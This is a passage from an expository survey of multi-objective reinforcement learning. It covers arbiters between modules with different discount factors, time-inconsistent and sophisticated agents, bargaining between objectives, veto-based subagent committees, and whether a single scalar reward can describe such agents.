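Modules with different discount factors assign different values to lasting effects, even if their rewards are in the same units. Every module values a single gain of 1 today at 1, but a lasting gain of 1 per step is worth 10 to a module with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 to one with a factor of 0.99. The second module therefore has ten times as much influence over permanent changes, but no extra influence over choices whose effects end today.

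Rescaling cannot remove this difference. Multiplying each module's values by 1 − γ makes a lasting gain of 1 per step worth 1 to both modules. But a single gain of 1 is then worth 0.1 to the less patient module and 0.01 to the more patient one, so the less patient module has ten times as much influence over brief effects.

Soft maximin can greatly magnify the difference between short- and long-horizon objectives. A lasting harm of 0.1 per step has a discounted value of −1 at γ = 0.9 and −10 at γ = 0.99. SFELLA turns these values into about −1.7 and −22,000, so the long-horizon objective can block almost any action that would harm it slightly but permanently.

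The Peril shows the other side of the problem. Each choice there affects only one day, so the patient module has no extra influence. For an agent in the habit of playing every day, the play module reports 1.0 for playing today and 0.5 for working, while the work module reports 0 and 0.3. The arbiters then behave as follows:

| Arbiter's rule | Playing today | Working today | What the agent does |
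|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 1.0 | 0.8 | Plays every day |
| Most to lose | Play would lose 0.5 if refused | Work would lose 0.3 if refused | Plays every day |
| Highest sum after rescaling to 0–1 | 1 | 1 | Depends on how it breaks ties |
| Work first, tolerance below 0.3 | Ruled out | Allowed | Works every day |
| Work first, tolerance of 0.3 or more | Allowed | Allowed | Plays every day |
| SFELLA | 0.69 | 0.67 | Plays every day |
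| Maximin | 0 | 0.3 | Switches between play and work |

The Sarsa modules correctly predict that the agent will go on playing, so they do not cause the problem here. The agent has the same options after either activity, so the gap of 0.2 between the sums stays the same whatever it does later. Russell and Zimdars's result does not apply either, because the discount factors differ.

Maximin behaves differently because it switches the agent to whichever objective is being neglected. An agent that always plays gets nothing from work, so it switches to work, then switches back once it always works and gets nothing from play. If its modules keep learning about its changing behaviour, it will hover around playing on 84% of days, which is worth 0.84 to play and 0.47 to work. Playing on a random 75% of days would be worth 0.75 to each, so maximin does not get the best possible result even for the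 worst-served objective.

None of these arbiters finds the best plan, which is to play once and then work. An arbiter that adds values can find this plan if it updates the modules' weights daily using Pitis's rule.

### Arrow's theorem and the common scale

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, raise a more general objection. They compare modules to voters with conflicting goals, and the arbiter to a voting system. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining people's rankings can have a short list of reasonable properties. Simpkins and Isbell summarise the version for arbiters, which has five conditions:

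| Condition | What it requires of the arbiter |
|---|---|
| Universality | It works for any set of modules |
| Unanimity | If every module prefers an action, the agent takes it |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The choice between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying one module's values by a positive number changes nothing |
| Non-dictatorship | No module always gets its way |

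If the agent has three or more actions, no arbiter can satisfy all five conditions. W-learning and adding up the modules' values both fail scale invariance. Strict priority with no tolerance makes the top module a dictator, except when it is indifferent.

Rescaling every module's values to run from 0 to 1 restores scale invariance but breaks independence. If the first module prefers action A and the second prefers B, the two actions tie with a total score of 1 each. Adding a third action, C, can break this tie. If C is as bad as A for the second module, and for the first module it is ten times as far below A as B is, then the first module's score for B rises from 0 to 0.9. B now wins by 1.9 to 1, although neither module's original values for A and B have changed.

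The usual reply is to give up scale invariance. If all the rewards are on a common scale, multiplying a module's values by ten means that its objective matters ten times as much, so the agent should respond. Arrow's theorem then doesn't rule out adding up the values. This is reasonable when one designer writes all the rewards and can say how many cans are worth one unit of upkeep. It is weaker when different people write the modules, and Simpkins and Isbell want programmers to be able to reuse each other's modules unchanged.

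When objectives have different time horizons, even a single designer who puts their rewards on a common scale must decide how the comparison should change over time. The designer might treat a can collected today as worth the same as a unit of upkeep today, but that does not settle whether a permanent improvement in upkeep should count ten times as much as an equal permanent improvement in can collection.

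Simpkins and Isbell's own solution, Arbi-Q, keeps scale invariance and makes the arbiter a kind of dictator. The arbiter has its own reward, which represents the agent's overall goal, and learns which module to follow in each state. It never compares the modules' values, so their scales don't matter.

Arbi-Q was tested on the rabbit task, using an independent score of 1 for eating, 0.5 for a step survived without eating and 0 for meeting the wolf. When the wolf module's rewards were multiplied by ten, the agent that added up the modules' values settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q's score did not fall. Arbi-Q also did equally well with Q-learning modules, since it uses only their preferred actions.

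The test favoured Arbi-Q in one respect, because its arbiter received the evaluation score as its reward, while the other agent had only the modules' rewards. Somebody has to write this overall reward, and so must still decide how to weigh food against safety. All the modules in the experiment had a discount factor of 0.9. If their factors differed, the arbiter would still need its own, which would determine how much later results counted in choosing between modules.

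### One network against four modules

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether separate modules help an agent learn. Their simulated animal had four bodily needs, such as food and water. It lived on a grid with a different resource concentrated near each corner, and could see only the nine squares around it. Each need had a target level of 5, but its level started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Moving to a square with a resource raised the matching level. The animal had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

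One version used a single neural network, rewarded for reducing an overall measure of distance from the four targets. The other used four smaller networks, each rewarded for one need, and an arbiter that added their values. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and received the same information.

The single network needed a long initial period of random exploration, and it did better as this period increased towards 10,000 steps. With only one step of random exploration, the modular agent matched or beat the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that modules provide exploration for one another. When the water module's values take the agent to a new corner, the food module also learns what is there.

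Halfway through some runs, one of the four internal levels was fixed at 20, far above its target. Over 50 runs, the modular agent kept the other three stable, while they drifted under the single network, with no clear recovery.

The choice of reward may explain part of this second result. In the published formula, the single network's overall distance is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four deviations. If one need moves from 2 units off target to 1 while the others are on target, either agent earns a reward of 3. If another need is stuck 15 units off target, the same improvement still earns the modular agent 3 but earns the single network only about 0.03. The single network may have failed because its reward for meeting the other needs had almost vanished, rather than because it lacked modules. A fairer test would reward it with the sum of the four modules' rewards.

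Dulberg and colleagues gave every network a discount factor of 0.5 because it worked best for the single network, so every need had the same horizon of two steps. Their results are evidence that modules can speed up learning when an agent has several short-term needs. The experiments did not include a need whose neglect does harm only much later. Adding up the modules' values could lead the agent to put off meeting such a need.

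## Bargaining between objectives and between present and future selves

An agent with several objectives can face two kinds of conflict. Its objectives may favour different actions at the same moment, in which case an arbiter decides between them. What it now wants to do tomorrow may also differ from what it will choose when tomorrow comes. Both conflicts can be treated as bargaining problems, but the second is harder to settle. The agent can weigh both objectives when it makes its plan, but its future self does not yet exist to agree to the plan, and its present self will not be there to enforce it later.

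### The sophisticated agent

The economist Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) considers a person who can foresee abandoning today's plan. One response is to precommit, by ensuring now that tomorrow's action will be the one that is best by today's standards. If that is impossible, the person can choose the best plan among those they would actually follow. An agent that does this is called sophisticated. It predicts its later choices correctly, which a replanning agent does not, but it cannot dictate them as a committed agent can.

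In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) model an agent whose discounting changes as it ages as a series of players in a game, one for each time step. Each player chooses only that step's action and ranks futures by that step's discount weights. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no player would gain by deviating alone, whatever has happened before.

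In one example with three steps, the agent can stop at the first step and receive 4, or receive 1 and go on. If it goes on, at the second step it can take 3 and finish, or take 1 and wait to receive 3 at the third step. At the first step, the agent weights the rewards from the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights the rewards from the two remaining steps by 3 and 1.

| Plan | Rewards | Value at the first step | Value at the second step |
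|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Go on, then finish | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A committed agent goes on, waits and gets 9. A replanning agent also sets out to get 9, but it changes its mind at the second step and gets 5. A sophisticated agent works backwards from the last choice and sees that it would finish early if it went on, so it stops at once and gets 8.

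If finishing at the second step gave a reward of 1 instead of 3, the second player would wait, so a sophisticated agent would go on. Raising that reward from 1 to 3 therefore makes the agent avoid the branch that contains it. Apart from ties, an agent that maximised a single discounted sum would never avoid a branch because a reward in it had increased. Lattimore and Hutter use these two cases to prove that sophisticated behaviour is not always equivalent to maximising a discounted sum.

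Lattimore and Hutter also prove that at least one equilibrium always exists in their setting, though there may be several. In another example, the agent can collect a single reward that grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. It cares only about the present step and the next one, and weights them equally. A replanning agent always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward. A sophisticated agent does collect it, but the date depends on what the players, which are the agent's selves at each step, expect of one another. If they expect to collect at odd-numbered steps, the first player takes 1/2, but if they expect to collect at even-numbered steps, the first player waits and the second takes 2/3. They count this ambiguity as a reason to give agents consistent discounting.

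Foresight can also harm later selves. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent whose first self uses a discount factor of 0.1 and whose later selves use 0.8. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 4 per step, make a round trip for 0 on the way out and 10 on the way back, or leave permanently for 4 at once and 3 at every later step. If the first self stayed, the later selves would make round trips, and the next step would bring no reward. The first self foresees this and leaves permanently, which raises its own value from 4.10 to 4.33 but lowers the next self's from 22.2 to 15.

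Finding an equilibrium can be hard too. With one fixed discount factor, a computer can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Gan and colleagues show that when the factor varies, computing even the first action of an equilibrium can take exponential time, even if the factor changes only once. This worst case arises because a short problem description can specify a change in the very distant future.

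### Work and play as a game

Lattimore and Hutter's theorems cover a single stream of rewards, but their method also works for the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day's self again chooses between play (0.5 a day, discounted by 0.5) and work (0.3 a day, discounted by 0.9).

If no self reacts to the past, playing every day is the only equilibrium, because today's choice cannot influence later choices. The sophisticated agent gets 1.00, the same as the replanning agent, and differs only in having predicted this outcome.

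Selves that remember the past can do better. Suppose they follow the rule "work until some self plays, then play for ever". Working is worth 3.00 to a self because it can expect all later selves to work too, while playing is worth 1.00 because all later selves will then play. Each self therefore works. The threat of endless play is credible because, once one self has played, no single later self would gain by working, since its successors would play anyway.

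The penalty need not last for ever, but it has to last long enough:

| What follows a day of play | Value of playing today | Value of working today | Does the self work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works | 3.20 | 3.00 | No |
| One more day of play, then work | 3.18 | 3.00 | No |
| Two more days of play, then work | 3.06 | 3.00 | No |
| Three more days of play, then work | 2.91 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 3.00 | Yes |

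The first row shows what happens if later selves forgive a lapse. Lapsing then pays 3.20, so every self lapses and the rule unravels.

Under the harshest rule, an agent that lapses faces endless play from the next day, worth 1.00. It would do better to forgive the lapse and start afresh, since working from that day is worth 3.00 and playing one last day before working is worth 3.20. The definition of equilibrium ignores this possibility because it considers only a self that deviates alone, not one that persuades all its successors to adopt a new rule. But if the first self expects a fresh start, the threat of endless play no longer deters it. The three-day penalty is more robust because the remaining plan is worth 3.06 when the penalty begins, so the agent would gain only 0.14 by shortening the penalty to one day. The three-day penalty also lets an agent recover from an accidental lapse.

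The game has many other equilibria. A rule that allows play every seventh day is worth at least 2.64 on every day of the week, so the threat of endless play can sustain it too. The same threat can sustain the committed agent's plan, which is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow's self could adopt this plan afresh, and nothing in the game makes day 0 the only day on which the agent may do so.

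### Personal rules, fines and planners

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower in similar terms in *Picoeconomics* (1992). He argues that someone with a personal rule, such as never drinking at lunchtime, treats each choice as a precedent. Giving in today makes them expect to give in on later days, so a whole series of outcomes depends on today's choice. In the Peril, a single day of play beats a single day of work by 0.5 to 0.3, but if today's choice settles the next four days, work wins by 1.03 to 0.94. The sums are the same as for the three-day penalty, but no later self has to impose a punishment. Instead, a lapse makes the person less confident that they will resist next time, which weakens their reason for resisting now.

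This also explains why exceptions are dangerous. A birthday may be distinctive enough that a drink sets no precedent, but a person who finds a special reason every day is back in the situation shown in the first row of the table. The argument is strongest when people predict their own behaviour from their record and act on the prediction, because today's lapse then affects later choices. Otherwise, a sceptic could object that the lapse is only evidence about those choices and does not cause them.

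Outside commitment does not depend on such expectations. Suppose the agent signs a contract on day 0 that fines it 0.25 for each later day of play. From day 1, play is worth 0.25 after the fine and work is worth 0.3, so the agent works and never pays the fine. On day 0, this outcome is worth 3.20, compared with 1.00 without a contract, so the agent would pay up to 2.20 for the contract. But on day 1 it would pay up to 0.20 to suspend the fine for a day, so the contract works only if cancelling it costs more than that. The contract also binds an agent that has since found a good reason to change its plan, whereas a personal rule could more easily allow the change.

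Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, argue that economists since Strotz had discussed precommitment without addressing self-control directly. In their model, a person consists of a planner, who cares about the whole lifetime, and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present period. The planner can limit a doer's options or make tempting ones less pleasant, for instance through guilt. The Peril's doer would work if guilt lowered the value of a day of play by more than 0.2.

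In the planner-doer model, the planner is present at every date, so it can enforce a rule that successive selves could only hope to keep. But the model assumes that the planner's own preferences are consistent, and it does not explain how objectives with different horizons could produce such a planner. If the planner reweighted work and play each morning, it would itself tell the doer to play, and the original problem would recur in the planner.

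### Weighted sums and Nash bargaining

Bargaining between objectives at a single moment raises the separate question of how much each should get. One answer is to use a fixed weighted sum. Another is John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree.

Suppose that Alice and Bob share a robot with ten free hours. Each hour is worth 2 to Alice or 1 to Bob.

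| Method | Value to each without agreement | Hours for Alice and Bob | Value to Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Makes no difference | 10 and 0 | 20 and 0 |
| Nash bargaining | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 | 10 and 5 |
| Nash bargaining | 8 and 0 | 7 and 3 | 14 and 3 |
| Nash bargaining | 0 and 4 | 3 and 7 | 6 and 7 |

The weighted sum gives Alice everything because she gets more from each hour. Nash's solution does not depend on the units, since multiplying all of Alice's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the best division stays the same. However, it depends heavily on the no-agreement outcome. In the third row, Alice could get 8 from a cheap robot of her own without an agreement, so Bob has to offer her more.

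When two owners bargain, the no-agreement outcome is a fact about the world, but for two objectives inside one agent it is much less clear what it should be, and the choice can determine the result. In the Peril, if the agent would otherwise sit idle, both objectives start from zero and the Nash solution is to play for three days and then work for ever, which gives play 0.875 and work 2.19. If the agent would otherwise procrastinate, play already gets its maximum of 1.00, so endless play is the only outcome that leaves neither objective worse off. The bargain then protects play's strong starting position, even though that position results from the procrastination the bargain was meant to fix.

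Nash bargaining does not prevent procrastination either. If the agent renegotiates the first of these bargains every morning, it always has three days of play ahead of it and never starts work. To avoid this, it has to keep to the original bargain, which is equivalent to giving play about 2.5 times as much weight as work on day 0 and then letting the weights shift with the discount factors. Bargaining can thus supply the starting weights that Harsanyi's theorem does not specify.

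However, weights alone cannot always describe the bargain. If Bob's weight is twice Alice's, every division of the ten hours has the same score of 20. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lists this among the unsolved problems of building a machine for two parties. A weighted sum may give several outcomes the same score, even though some are worse for one party than walking away. He also points out that people have an incentive to exaggerate their alternatives. If Bob can convince Alice that he would get 4 without her when he would really get nothing, his share rises from five hours to seven.

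### When the parties expect different things

Critch's main result concerns parties who have different beliefs about the world as well as different goals. He developed it with Stuart Russell and, in a 2018 paper, with Nishant Desai. He wanted to make sharing an AI system more attractive than building rival ones, whether the parties are a couple with a household robot or two nations that might otherwise race each other.

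*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

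No fixed weights can produce a policy under which both people expect 27. If each person has between a third and two thirds of the weight, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If the weights are more unequal, it favours the same person whatever the colour. At exactly a third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of the options, but at least one person still expects less than 27.

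The robot can carry out the bet by multiplying each party's weight, after each observation, by the probability that party had assigned to it. If both start with a weight of 0.5, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10.

Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto optimal policy must follow this rule for some starting weights. They imagine that a hidden coin toss has decided whether the world works as Alice believes and her utility should be maximised, or works as Bob believes and his should be. Any policy that is Pareto optimal for the two of them is optimal for this imaginary problem, with the starting weights as the coin's probabilities. Each observation is evidence about how the coin landed, and Bayes' rule gives the new weights. When Alice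 and Bob share the same beliefs, observations give no evidence about the coin, so the weights stay fixed and the policy maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum.

The rule combines easily with discounting if the parties' utilities are sums of rewards discounted from the start. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9, and each day the robot observes something that Alice had given a probability of 0.9 and Bob a probability of 0.5. Each day, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so their relative weights stay the same. The most patient party is therefore certain to prevail in the long run only if no other party keeps predicting much better.

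One reason to hesitate before building such a robot is that Alice and Bob cannot both be right about the cake. Under any single set of probabilities, the bet has an expected total value of 30 and the split has 40. A robot that weighted Alice and Bob equally and used its own probabilities, as Pitis suggests, would therefore split the cake. The case for the bet depends on respecting each person's beliefs even though at least one of them is badly mistaken.

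The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch accepts that this is unrealistic when Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not. Alice would then want to learn from him and might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information.

The bet also requires commitment, just as a plan to start work tomorrow does. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob expects to get nothing and has good reason to ask for a new agreement with equal weights. Critch and Russell therefore have hope for such contracts only if the parties are willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

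### Parts that can veto a change

An agent with several objectives can reject any change that is worse for one of them, rather than weigh them against each other. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) illustrates this with a two-member committee that chooses pizza and must agree unanimously to every swap. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Both would agree to swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and to swap any of these for a pizza with both toppings. But they would not agree to swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, because the member who would lose their preferred topping would veto it.

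The committee as a whole has incomplete preferences, meaning it does not rank some pairs of options. Unlike an indifferent agent, which would swap in either direction for a tiny payment, the committee keeps whatever it has, even if someone offers a slightly better mushroom pizza. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) gives a similar explanation for incompleteness in individuals, who may find several utility functions reasonable and reach no verdict when these conflict.

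A standard argument for expected-utility maximisation is that other agents can be exploited. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can lead them around this circle, charging a small fee for each swap. The pizza committee can't be exploited this way because each member vetoes any swap that would leave them worse off. Wentworth argues that any preferences without such circles, over a finite set of options, can be represented by a committee with vetoes. He suggests that people may be more like committees than single maximisers, since their choices often depend on how they reached their present position. Markets also behave this way, since their choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, who will not spontaneously vote to redistribute it.

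Vetoes can stop procrastination, but they preserve bad plans as well as good ones. Suppose the agent in the Peril already has a plan, and changes it only if the change would not reduce the plan's value for either work or play. On day 0 it plans to play once and then work. On day 1 the rest of the plan is worth 0 for play and 3.00 for work. Another day of play would reduce the value for work to 2.70, so the work objective blocks it and the agent starts work as planned. But if the original plan was to play forever, the play objective blocks every move towards work.

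### Giving up vetoes by contract

Wentworth later withdrew his claim that such committees waste nothing, after Nate Soares persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the new argument with another pizza committee, whose members are called John and David. These are three of their options:

| Pizza | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
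| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. Before any offers arrive, they could agree to give up their vetoes. Suppose this leaves them with anchovy instead of mushroom 10% of the time, and with pepperoni instead of anchovy another 10%. David gains 0.2 from the first change and loses 0.1 from the second, while John loses 0.1 from the first and gains 0.2 from the second. Each is better off by 0.1 on average.

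If one kind of offer is more common than the other, the contract can decide at random whether each veto lapses, with probabilities chosen so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The overall result is that pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences of this kind has an incentive to complete them, and that it becomes a single utility maximiser unless the bargaining fails.

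The argument has weak points, which its authors acknowledge. John and David consider only the next pizza when they trade but think ahead when they sign the contract, which is odd unless the contract comes from a designer or from evolution. If they do think ahead when they trade, the value of each pizza depends on how much time is left, and the contract may have to specify a whole policy. They also need to agree about which offers are likely, although a disagreement might let them make bets like the one over the cake.

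The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument applies only to agents that use vetoes without looking ahead. He proposed a different rule, called Caprice, under which the agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence would end at least as well for every utility function and better for one. The agent then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. An agent that has mushroom, and knows it can swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni, will not keep the mushroom. It avoids the loss without ranking anchovy against the other two.

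Wentworth replied that an agent seldom knows which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered by treating an uncertain sequence of trades as a lottery. In the pizza example, an agent with mushroom can swap it for anchovy, and would then swap anchovy for pepperoni if offered the chance. If the probability of that offer is 50%, the first swap is worth an average of 2.5 to David and 2 to John, compared with 1 and 2 for keeping the mushroom, so the agent accepts it. If the probability is 25%, John's average falls to 1.5 and the agent may refuse.

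Another commenter thought that refusing the swap would still be a mistake, because the swap never turns out worse. It leads either to pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or to anchovy, which the agent does not rank below mushroom. Thornley replied that this standard produces circular preferences. Someone might be unable to rank a career as a musician against one as an accountant, even if either salary changed slightly. By the commenter's standard, they should prefer the musician's job to a coin toss between a slightly worse-paid musician's job and a slightly better-paid accountant's job. They should prefer that toss to the ordinary accountant's job, and the ordinary accountant's job to a toss between a slightly worse-paid accountant's job and a slightly better-paid musician's job. But they should also prefer this second toss to the original musician's job.

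An agent that follows Thornley's Caprice rule can have incomplete preferences without knowingly choosing something worse, but its preferences may not stay incomplete. One commenter suggested that such an agent gradually completes them, because each arbitrary choice commits it to a ranking it did not have before. Thornley agreed that this could happen after enough choices, though perhaps only after a very long time. He also conceded that the agent may not object to someone filling in the gaps sooner, since the new preferences would not make it do anything it now ranks as worse, and he had not yet found a solution to this.

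## When such an agent is equivalent to a single-reward optimiser

Wentworth and Lorell's contract would turn a committee into a single maximiser, but some other agents with several objectives may already be equivalent to single-reward optimisers. This equivalence can mean that some single reward describes the agent's behaviour, that this reward is simple enough to be useful, or that the agent works by maximising it. A mechanical thermostat is equivalent in the first two senses but not the third. It behaves like an agent rewarded for keeping a room at 20 °C, and this reward helps to predict when the heating will come on, but the device contains only a metal strip and a switch.

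Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish a weak and a strong sense in which a reward can describe an agent. In the weak sense, the agent's policy only has to be optimal for the reward. Every deterministic stationary policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other. In the strong sense, the reward must rank all policies as the agent ranks them, including those it would never choose. Skalse and Abate mostly use the strong sense because learners rarely find the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

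### Equal discount factors

If an agent adds up its objectives with fixed weights and they all share one discount factor, a single reward describes it in both senses, because the weighted sum of the returns equals the return of the weighted sum of the rewards. For example, if the can robot used γ = 0.9 for both objectives, with weights of 0.8 on cans and 0.2 on upkeep, a step of searching would earn 0.8 and a step of servicing 0.02. This equality holds for every policy and environment, so the combined reward still describes the robot if it moves to a new building.

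Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward using the same states and discount factor can rank all policies in the same order as the agent only if the agent combines its objectives as a weighted sum. Maximin, which values a policy by its lowest-scoring objective, can't be reproduced this way. Suppose that an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses at each step between earning 1 for objective A and 1 for objective B. If it chooses A with probability *p*, the objectives are worth 10*p* and 10(1 − *p*), so maximin ranks *p* = 0.5 above both *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. Under any such single reward, the policy's value is a straight line in *p*, so it can't be higher at *p* = 0.5 than at both ends.

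An agent with strict priorities can pass the weak test and fail the strong one. Suppose an agent uses its second objective only to break ties on the first, and can choose between policies worth (10, 0), (10, 3) and (9, 100). It picks the second policy, as does a weighted sum with weights of 1,000 and 1. Now add a policy that follows the third policy one time in a thousand and the second otherwise, which is worth (9.999, 3.097). The agent ranks this new policy below the first, but the weighted sum ranks it above, at 10,002.1 against 10,000. A larger weight on the first objective corrects this comparison, but the same error then appears when the probability of following the third policy is small enough.

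### Different discount factors

In the Procrastinator's Peril, no Markovian reward on the original state reproduces a committed agent's ranking of plans. A single reward can do so if the state also includes the date, as in Carmon's method, or the current weights, as in Pitis's. This reward is still simple enough to be useful, but to predict the agent, an observer must know when it made its plan. An observer who saw it only on day 0 would expect it to keep playing.

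An agent that combines its objectives nonlinearly needs more memory. To give one ride in each neighbourhood, the robot taxi of Peng and colleagues must serve a passenger in A and then drive away from A, so what it should do depends on more than its location. Their algorithm keeps track of the time and of the reward collected so far for each objective.

The replanning agent plays every day, so a reward of 1 for play and 0 for work describes its behaviour perfectly. But endless play scores highest under this reward, while the agent prefers endless work to endless play every day. If it were offered one irrevocable choice between the two, it would choose work, whereas an agent maximising the fitted reward would choose play.

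No reward that depends only on the day's activity can explain both choices. The daily choices require play to be worth at least as much as work, and the irrevocable choice requires work to be worth at least as much as play. Both conditions hold only if the two are worth the same, but then every policy is optimal and the reward can't be used to predict what the agent will do. Each morning the agent maximises that morning's weighted sum, but no single ranking of whole futures explains the series of choices. Lattimore and Hutter prove a similar result for sophisticated agents, which foresee their own changes of mind.

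### Vetoes and incomplete preferences

A reward assigns a number to every outcome, and any two numbers are either equal or ranked. Wang (2025) therefore argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a global reward function presupposes complete preferences. The pizza committee keeps pepperoni even when someone offers a slightly better mushroom pizza. By the small improvement test, as philosophers call it, this means the committee lacks a preference rather than being indifferent, so no single number for each pizza can represent its preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* likewise concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must exclude goals with incomparable values.

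Having several objectives doesn't by itself make preferences incomplete. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, since each is better for some objective, but nobody finds the choice between them hard. An agent that only lists Pareto optimal options cannot tell easy choices like this from hard ones.

Whether an agent is equivalent to a single-reward optimiser also depends on where one draws its boundary. Wang describes research by Bertsimas and colleagues on rules for allocating donor livers. Each rule gives every patient a single score, such as medical urgency minus a penalty for distance, so it ranks any two patients unless they tie. The researchers compared hundreds of these rules by their effects on deaths, regional inequality and transport distance, and left policymakers to choose among the best ones. The chosen rule is a single-score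 optimiser, but an agent that includes the policymakers may not be, since they may have no complete ranking of the options.

A reward can still describe what the committee does. If the state includes the pizza it has, the reward can be 1 for keeping mushroom when someone offers pepperoni and 1 for keeping pepperoni when someone offers mushroom. The four cases compare as follows:

| Agent | Can one reward match its ranking of plans? | Can one reward match its behaviour? |
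|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal discount factors | Yes, on the original states | Yes, on the original states |
| Weighted sum, different factors, committed | Yes, if the state includes the date or the current weights | Yes, with the same addition |
| Weighted sum, different factors, replanning | Only the ranking of one particular day | Yes, but the reward contradicts the agent's own rankings |
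| Vetoes | No, because the ranking has gaps | Yes, if the state includes what the agent already has |

### Is scalar reward enough?

Sutton's reward hypothesis is about goals. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the related claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote the earlier paper's example of an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn to classify pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company.

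Silver and colleagues argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different trade-offs over time. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case that a solution to the general problem will also solve. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar case is the special one, because a scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, but not the reverse. They add that weighted sums miss some balanced policies and cannot represent strict priority of one objective over another.

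Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single reward signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response while an animal can put off eating for hours or days. The difference in timing alone does not show this. An animal with one reward and one discount factor would also pull its paw out of a fire at once and postpone a meal, because a burn gets worse within seconds and hunger takes much longer to do harm. Better evidence would be that the same delay reduces the value of food and the value of pain relief by different proportions, after allowing for changes in the body during the delay.

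They also argue from biology that the brain's "exchange rate" between goods depends on context, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. But a Markovian reward can depend on hunger if the state includes it, so the argument counts only against a reward with fixed values for food and water, not against scalar reward in general.

Their point about usefulness is stronger. Even if a squirrel's behaviour did maximise a reward for survival, knowing this would not be enough to explain how the squirrel works or to write a reward that makes a robot behave like a squirrel. Silver and colleagues could be right that a suitable scalar reward exists, and designers might still find it easier to specify several objectives.

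### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no matching Markovian reward. It proves this for each of three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions.

In an example based on one of theirs, a robot alternates between two rooms and either vacuums or dusts in each. Its owner wants it to do a different job in each room and doesn't mind which room gets which job.

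| Policy | Value under any Markovian reward (before discounting) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum room 1, dust room 2 | V₁ + D₂ | Yes |
| Dust room 1, vacuum room 2 | D₁ + V₂ | Yes |
| Vacuum both | V₁ + V₂ | No |
| Dust both | D₁ + D₂ | No |

V₁ is the reward for vacuuming room 1, and so on. The two acceptable policies have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher values than the other two. Discounting multiplies the rewards in room 2 by the same factor in every row, so the totals remain equal.

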